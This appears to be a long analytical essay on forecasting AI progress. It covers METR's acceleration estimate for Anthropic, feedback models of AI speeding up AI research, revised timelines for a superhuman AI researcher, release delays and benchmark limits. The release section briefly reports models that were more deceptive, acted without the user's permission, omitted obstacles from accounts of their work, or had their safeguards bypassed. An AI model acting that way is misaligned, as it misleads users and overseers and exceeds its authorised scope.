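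Staff also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One researcher told METR that people used to pass over certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If these extra experiments are less promising on average than those people would have run anyway, the productivity that staff experience will rise faster than the quality of the models. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also fit quite different numbers.

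### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR lists in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers can't see the missing parts or judge whether METR interpreted them well. The evaluators write that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

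The most important missing information for near-term forecasts is METR's analysis of bottlenecks at Anthropic, which Thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted. METR saw no evidence that limits on better methods, computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but a forecaster would also want to know how much room METR saw in each area. METR does not put much confidence in its conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

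Brinsa objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence. Nobody outside can repeat the analysis, the part readers can examine allows an acceleration as low as 1.1, and METR's own team did not fully agree. METR accepts much of this. It says the report does not make the evidence transparent, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the data. But it stands by the estimate of about two, which rests partly on evidence it could not publish.

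Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, responded for the company in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

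This defence is reasonable for descriptions of training methods. It is harder to apply to a simple statement of how fast the company is moving, which would help competitors much less, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was of each kind. McCandlish's agreement adds little independent support, since he works for the company that supplied the data. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence that METR is independent, because it read the private version and then said publicly that the company had understated its pace.

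McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Such a report can add detail, but it can't replace an outside check, because the company would again choose which internal data to show. Thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full version.

A forecaster who gives the hidden evidence no weight can still use the published range of 1.1 to 2.9. At those rates, even if the acceleration stayed constant, the next twelve months at Anthropic would bring as much progress as 13 to 35 months at the earlier pace.

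## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research

If AI is causing most of the speed-up at Anthropic, the speed-up should not stay constant, because each better model would accelerate work on the next one. Forecasters then need to know how strong this feedback is as well as how fast progress is now. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher at least a year earlier, largely because of METR's estimate for a single company.

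### Faster researchers and faster progress

Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some experiments lead to better training methods, which make the next model more useful to the researchers. People still direct this work. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

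Uplift is larger than the acceleration it produces, partly because researchers have to wait for experiments and training runs. Someone also has to choose which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call research taste. And some progress comes from training on more chips, which would happen without new ideas.

Suppose that half of progress at the old pace came from more computing power and half from better methods. Suppose also that, with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, the pace of finding better methods grows with the square root of researchers' productivity. Both assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how much gets lost between the person and the company:

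| Uplift of researchers | Pace of finding better methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

An overall acceleration of 1.7 therefore requires researchers to be about six times as productive, so Lifland and colleagues consider it much more significant than an uplift of 1.7.

The uplift is hard to measure. In late 2024, four researchers at frontier companies estimated that AI was speeding up their whole company's progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Anthropic's surveys gave much higher numbers in 2026, but METR (2026) criticised the survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid surveys. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, he argued that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies, under standard economic assumptions, an individual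 uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. In the table, an individual uplift of 2 speeds up the whole company's progress by only a fifth.

### A model of the feedback

Let C be the progress a company has made since some starting date, measured in years at the old pace. Without feedback, C grows by one each year. Now suppose that the pace doubles whenever C grows by k:

dC/dt = 2^(C/k)

The left side is the current pace, which starts at 1, and a smaller k means stronger feedback. After t years, the company has made this much progress:

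C = −k × log₂(1 − 0.693t/k)

| Time since the start | Progress if k = 1 | Progress if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.61 years | 0.55 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.4 years | 5.1 years | 1.9 years |

After six months, the two curves differ by only about three weeks of progress at the old pace. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, that is about one point, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. Eleven months later, the gap exceeds three years of progress. A forecaster can therefore measure the present accurately and still not know which curve the company is on. With k = 1, the formula gives infinite progress after 1.44 years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

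The formula leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements early, so each further one takes more work. If staff and computing power stay fixed, and every m years' worth of progress makes the next improvement twice as hard to find, the pace becomes:

dC/dt = 2^(C/k − C/m)

With k = 1 and m = 2, difficulty cancels half of the feedback, and the company follows the k = 2 column of the table. After 1.4 years, it has made 1.9 years of progress instead of 5.1. If k and m are equal, feedback and difficulty cancel out and the pace never changes. With k = 2 and m = 1, progress slows, and the company makes only 0.86 years of progress in the first year.

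Real companies keep hiring and buying chips. If those additions grow just fast enough that they would have kept progress at its old pace, k = 1 and m = 2 give 2.8 years of progress in 1.4 years. So diminishing returns can remove much of an explosion and still leave a considerable speed-up.

### The AI Futures Project's August forecast

In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to base forecasts on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtracted 1 and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the engineers.

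Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift at which engineers become replaceable at 20, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His evidence for the starting value ranged from 1.04, which he considered something like a lower bound, to an average of 4 in an Anthropic survey. With a starting uplift of 1.25, the same calculation would have given early 2029.

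The project also ran a fuller simulation that included computing power, research taste and the feedback from automation, and that produced a range of possible futures for each author's assumptions. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Other forecasts were also cautious. Kwa had published a simpler model in February that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, and according to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

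### Six routes to a date

Then METR published its estimate for Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was now multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. This matches 80% of the extra pace in METR's main benchmark analysis, since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although Second Thoughts notes that the project's own earlier grading put uplift at only 17% of what the scenario predicted.

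On 10 November, all of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. They also gave a chance of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their simulation supported the revision:

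| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | Staff's reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
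| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | During 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | AI speeds up progress by 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives the later of its two dates when it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. It doesn't depend on the feedback getting stronger, so a forecaster who doubts that AI will keep accelerating research could still accept a date in 2027. It does depend on the recent pace lasting and on taste improving along with the benchmarks.

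The date based on uplift per ECI point depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If it wasn't helping meaningfully, the whole rise happened within twelve months and the method gives July. If the staff reports are accurate, the rise began earlier and was more gradual, and the method gives December.

The filtered simulation produces the earliest date. The project kept the August model and selected only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. In the median selected run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. The dates moved later when the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this excluded many of the fastest runs, which had begun accelerating at a different time.

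The August model had treated a speed-up of this size as very unlikely, so the selected runs contain unusual combinations of assumptions. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, selecting runs does not fix that. Those combinations may be wrong too, which would make February 2027 a poor guide. The project considered whether different parameter values or changes to the model itself could explain the miss, but its analysis was preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

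One likely source of the error is that AI Futures Project had earlier lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. This was a significant reason why its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* had. METR's review suggests that partial automation speeds up research more than the project then expected. In May, METR had similarly criticised Anthropic's risk argument for not considering that research could speed up substantially before AI fully took it over.

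### Whether feedback can sustain itself

Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only if software improvements can keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this self-sustaining acceleration and ask when it would occur.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computation to train a model of a given ability. Past gains in efficiency affect new discoveries directly, usually by making them harder, and also indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with research. The acceleration sustains itself if:

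direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discoveries) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.5% directly and by another 0.3% indirectly, by making AI 1% more capable. Because the total, 0.8, is below 1, discovery speeds up by less than efficiency grows, and the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1. In AI, keeping the growth rate from falling therefore requires a strong indirect effect, which shortages of human labour, computing power or data could weaken.

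Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough calculation with the ECI. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. From the uplift engineers reported, they estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, progress would slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

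The paper warns that the 9% is not constant and has risen lately. More recent figures could put it on either side of the threshold, and they rely on polls too informal to settle which. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's models went from gaining about 15 points a year on the company's index to about 29. In informal polls, staff reported twice the uplift from their newest internal model that they had a few months earlier. If "a few months" means three, productivity grew by 10% per point, and if it means two, by 15%.

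Even 9% is compatible with METR's finding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate theoretical paper, points out that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. A company that adds chips and staff every year can also double its pace even if the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration without them. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration either, because the research-taste method predicts one if progress continues at its recent pace. Whether acceleration becomes self-sustaining matters more for how fast AI improves afterwards.

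Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress costs more than the last and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that models improved very suddenly at mathematics, and argues that AI research is similar because great persistence can uncover many easy improvements that people never had time to try. This could explain a burst of progress at Anthropic, but easy improvements run out, so it is less clear that the burst would continue.

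Analysts also disagree about what is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising a training method against a clear score, from the broad capabilities the rest of the economy needs. Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Infobae reports that METR acknowledges the index could exaggerate the real improvement. Naam thinks the project's new dates are wrong for a related reason, based on how companies' own staff use AI.

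### How far one estimate should move a forecast

METR's estimate has some other support. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. But that figure comes from the same company, as do the staff reports and automation ratings behind several of the project's extrapolations. The extrapolations' agreement on 2027 or 2028 is therefore weaker support than the same number of independent methods would provide.

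It is also uncertain how much of the speed-up AI caused. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that reasoning models caused the 2024 acceleration, so a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing much of the research. In 2026 Redwood Research also expected faster progress from larger training runs and better harnesses. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but 凤凰网 notes that the published report omits the evidence for this.

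Small changes in the estimate of AI's contribution have large effects on the forecast. In the simple feedback model without diminishing returns, two measurements of the pace are enough to calculate k. If AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 in May, the November figure determines how soon the curve becomes vertical:

| AI-driven speed-up in November | Time until the curve becomes vertical |
|---|---|
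| 1.4 | 3 years |
| 1.7 | 14 months |
| 2.0 | 9 months |

All three November values fit within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration if AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration. The spread in dates shows how one uncertain estimate can move a forecast from the distant future to next year, though none of these dates is a realistic forecast of superintelligence.

By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts at 4% for a speed-up of at least 1.7x should move to 50% only if the new evidence is 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one. If the evidence is five times as likely, the forecaster should move to 17%. A ratio of 24 is hard to justify from METR's report alone, because METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3x, which is below the 1.7x threshold.

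This calculation depends on how much the project believed its August model, and it did not believe it completely. The 4% came from one version of a simulation, and after a surprise this large, it is reasonable to trust the simulation less and simpler trends more. Those trends still point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The project was therefore right to move its dates much earlier, but the evidence does not support much confidence that the milestone will arrive before the end of 2027. Thezvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and not just a possibility, but would still be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

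The next few internal models should help test the revision. If AI's contribution really rose from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November and the feedback model holds, it will reach about 2.9 by May 2027. If it is still near 1.7 at that point, progress will be fast but the feedback will be much weaker than the earliest dates require.

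## Why release dates and adoption are hard to predict

A forecaster who knew exactly how good the next internal models are still could not say when the public will get to use them. Test scores tend to follow a trend because they reflect many small improvements, but release dates depend on a few people who can change their plans overnight. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded "last night", after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its coming model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then slowed the model's development and release. Past release dates would have given a forecaster no sign of this slowdown, even a day earlier.

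### From a trained model to general use

After training a model, a company tests its safety, improves security where necessary, finds enough chips to run it, and decides who gets it first. Governments and competitors can also affect the timing. Small risks of delay add up. If a release depends on six independent steps and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

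Bad results in safety tests can stop a release altogether, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) had described GPT-6 Astra as the company's most aligned model to date and far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Anyone who assumed that improvement would continue would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to pass.

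A worse result does not always stop a release, though. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 50 days after news broke that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both models more often fail to mention obstacles when they describe their work. In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse requests, said it was investigating the omissions, and released both. Outsiders would struggle to predict which flaws the company will accept.

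OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026 to improve security. After the July incident involving Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it restarted one large reinforcement-learning run only on 28 August. In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune reported on 24 October that this second pause had ended on 1 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Someone forecasting in mid-October when training would resume may therefore have been forecasting an event that had already happened.

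The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI made no progress during them, and time horizons double every four months, its next model's horizon would be about 13% shorter than without the pauses. METR could not detect such a small difference. But a 25-day delay can easily push a release past the deadline in a forecasting question.

A company also needs enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use a new model, although it can release the model sooner if it limits use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when the company brought back Claude Fable 5 in July, many subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it for the first week and had to use credits after that. Making models cheaper to run also helps companies serve more people. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) cites tests by the benchmarking company Artificial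 Analysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra.

Companies often release models in stages, so a single model can have several release dates. On 3 September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Some of its published hacking scores came from a version with special access, not the one most customers use. GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying ChatGPT users on launch day, but its restrictions make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A question about whether "a public model" can complete a hacking task therefore needs to specify the version.

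A government order can take a model out of use after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government had learned of a report that researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, so a forecaster who considered only the model's capabilities would have had little reason to expect the order. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

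A US executive order in June also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. In August, companies still did not know how long these reviews would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Reviews can delay a release, but they may also make a sudden order like the one in June less likely.

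Competition can speed up a release, but it can also make a late model not worth releasing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June. By mid-July it was late, partly because of problems with coding, according to a Bloomberg report described by Southern (2026) in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for selected partners and no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. Google gave no public release date for Argon. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* lists paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan as next to get access. By mid-November, Google had introduced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

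Carbon scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, and Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% below its predecessor's. The release looks like a response to competitors, but according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it also came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Outsiders cannot tell whether competition or the debut affected the release date.

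Competitors' plans also affect how willing a company is to wait. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. In September, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed.

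### How announced dates turned out

Companies' own plans and announcements can serve as release forecasts:

| Plan or announcement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Pro in June | Google never released it |
| Anthropic, 30 June: Fable 5 returns tomorrow | It returned on 1 July |
| OpenAI, 1 September: GPT-6 Astra "soon" | The first organisations got it on 3 September |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra in October | OpenAI scrapped it in September |

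The two announcements that came true were made only a day or two before the event, and one was too vague to be proved wrong quickly. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and cancelled models attract more attention than those released on time. But the failures show that even the people who decide on a release can be wrong about it a month or more ahead.

A forecast of a release date should also allow for the possibility that the company never releases the model:

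P(release by the deadline) = P(release at any time) × P(on time, if released)

Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has an 85% chance of ever coming out, and a 70% chance of meeting the deadline if it does. The chance of release by the deadline is then about 60%. Someone who considers only how long a delay might last would say 70%, because they ignore the chance that the model never comes out. The possible errors are also lopsided, because a company can release a model a year late but can hardly release it a year early.

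Questions about capabilities depend less on what happens to a particular model. For example, the question "Will OpenAI release a model that scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index this year?" resolved yes on 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, compared with about 57 for its predecessor. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better model than they would have if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October.

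### Revenue, users and firms

Demand can surprise a developer even after a release. Anthropic had planned enough computing capacity for its business to grow tenfold in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times, its chief executive said in Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026). If that rate compounds the quarter's growth, business roughly tripled in three months, while Anthropic had planned for growth of about 1.8 times. That would put demand nearly 70% above plan by the end of March, which is a large error but much smaller than the eightfold difference between the annual rates.

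ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users later than OpenAI had intended. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the US Census Bureau, has also risen slowly, from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that rate, it would reach about 31% after another eighteen months.

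These measures can move differently because revenue depends on how much each customer uses AI, while the other two count only users. A firm that starts sending AI agents ten times as much work may pay far more, but it still counts as one firm in the Census measure. A forecaster who expects revenue to grow fivefold should therefore not expect similar growth in the share of firms using AI.

Price changes also complicate revenue forecasts. After OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20%, it had to sell 25% more to keep revenue the same. If the new model also needs less text to finish a task, the number of tasks has to rise by more than 25%. A forecaster could correctly predict a better model and wider use but still overestimate revenue.

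### When a forecast changes the outcome

OpenAI's August warning about GPT-6 Astra was partly a forecast of what the model might be able to do, and it led the company to strengthen its protections before release. If nobody uses the model for a major attack, that won't show the warning was wrong, because the protections may have prevented one.

A simple example shows how this affects a published probability. Suppose a serious incident has a 20% chance of happening if nobody prepares and a 5% chance if people do. Suppose also that the chance that people prepare is twice the probability p that a forecaster publishes. The real chance of an incident is then:

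0.20 − 0.15 × 2p = 0.20 − 0.30p

Suppose an event has a 20% chance if companies add no further protections, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts protections that lower that chance by 0.3 points. Publishing 20% would then lower the real chance to 14%, and the only forecast that would remain correct after people read it is about 15.4%. In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will react, so it is more useful to publish a conditional forecast, such as "20% if companies add no further protections".

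Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If investors expect rapid progress and pay for more chips, companies can run more experiments and train larger models. A cautious sales forecast can limit sales, because a company that buys only enough chips for tenfold growth may have to turn away customers if demand grows faster.

The AI Futures Project therefore made its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 conditional on no one deliberately and substantially slowing development. The word "substantially" needs a definition. OpenAI's 11-day pause was deliberate, but it would explain little of a one-year error in a forecast. A forecasting question could define a substantial slowdown as a leading company confirming that it paused training of its most capable models for at least 60 days.

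A forecaster should also say how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving on time without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall probability of arriving on time is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Without the probability of the condition, a company planning for 2027 does not know how much weight to give the conditional forecast, and the forecaster can avoid a penalty whenever the condition fails.

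A forecast conditional on nobody slowing AI down is hard to score even when nobody does, because people are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing fastest. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If nobody could intervene, a milestone would have a 90% chance of arriving on time with fast progress and 10% with slow progress, or 50% on average. But suppose companies or governments intervene 60% of the time when progress is fast and 10% of the time when it is slow. Slow progress then accounts for most of the cases in which nobody intervenes, so the milestone arrives on time in only 35% of those cases. A forecaster who said 50% would be right about what would happen if nobody could intervene, but would look too optimistic when judged only on the cases in which nobody did.

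## Why test scores do not settle how much real work AI can do

Once people have access to a model, its effects depend on how much of their work it can do, which test scores only partly show. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would succeed half the time on test tasks that take people 12 hours. Eight months later, when better models were available, OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of the company's research tasks that would take people two to four hours.

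### What the tests leave out

Lee points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. One of METR's tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips, without changing what the program does. It takes people about eight hours, and a computer can check the result. Someone doing the same job at a trading firm might have to ask colleagues what they use the program for, and might learn halfway through that those colleagues need something else. The colleagues might also disagree about whether the new code was good enough. Lee expects such complications to matter more as AI takes on tasks that last weeks.

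METR named several of these differences when it introduced the time horizon. According to the list Witkin quotes, a computer can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements, and no task involves working or competing with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or heavily penalise a single mistake. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model it had tested by early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. Doing so would have given a more sober picture of what models could do at the time, but forecasters also need to know whether scores on messy tasks rise as fast as scores on tidy ones.

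There is some evidence that AI time horizons grow at similar rates across different kinds of work, even when their lengths differ greatly. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises a comparison of nine benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics to self-driving, in which models generally improved at similar rates. Horizons for visual computer tasks, however, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Because the comparison covered only benchmarks, it can't show how fast models improve at work that is hard to score.

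Code that passes a test may still be unfinished by a programmer's standards. METR gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not use as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. The agents probably had the information they needed. METR read all the task descriptions and judged that the tasks required no private knowledge, since the developers discuss everything in public. At most companies, agents would also lack information they need.

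Eighteen tasks are too few to show how often this happens, and METR's summary comes with a caveat against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But METR later found the same problem with SWE-bench, according to a note listed in its *Progress Report* (2026). Many solutions that pass the benchmark's tests are not good enough for the projects to adopt.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 covered tasks that require judgement as well as the longer TH2 suite. Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In a similar exercise in September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a collection of conceptual arguments that already had ratings.

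Some recent AI-designed evaluations were probably acceptable, but none was especially useful to METR's staff. Newsroom America writes that the staff considered none of them useful. But the same article quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The newest models could hardly have reached the bar if every design had been worthless.

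This is a demanding test, because METR's researchers design evaluations professionally and may already have had the better ideas. The result also depends on the taste of a few judges at one organisation. The result still matters for the AI Futures Project's forecasts, one of which assumes that models' research taste improves along with their benchmark scores. METR's ratings suggest that models' judgement improved within a year, but ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

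Training methods give a reason to expect AI models' judgement to lag behind their skill in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check each attempt, as it can in those fields. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not find out for months whether it was a good one, so a company gets far fewer examples of such choices to train on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative evaluations, and he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

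GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of this imbalance. It has one of the highest scores on Artificial Analysis' index, but thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model often misinterprets what users want and that most feedback has been negative. This is one commentator's impression of early reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company has more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

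AI can fall behind people in research even when the result is easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR estimated it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run:

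| Model | Improvement over the record |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None that held up when METR checked it |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% |

The longest expenditure horizon was $3,300, the budget above which a person became a better buy than the agent. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and companies have since released stronger models. But the result fits a pattern from METR's earlier tests, in which agents find easy improvements quickly and fall behind as the work gets harder.

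### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. The company estimated both the success rates and the time the tasks would take people:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

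In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at success rates between about a quarter and a third more than doubled in seven months. That is rapid progress, but these tasks are far shorter than those on METR's chart. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

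Google published similar data with Gemini 4 Argon, but only for one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 critique, Naam used both companies' figures to estimate how long a task can be before agents succeed less than 80% of the time. The estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

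Naam then estimated what METR's chart would imply for current models. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The horizons he calculated from this rule were 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

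### Whether 33 and 41 compare like with like

Multiplying Naam's figures gives benchmark horizons of almost nine hours for the OpenAI comparison and about six for Google. Both come from extending a rule of thumb to newer models, not from METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. That is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's 9, so a large gap remains without the extrapolation.

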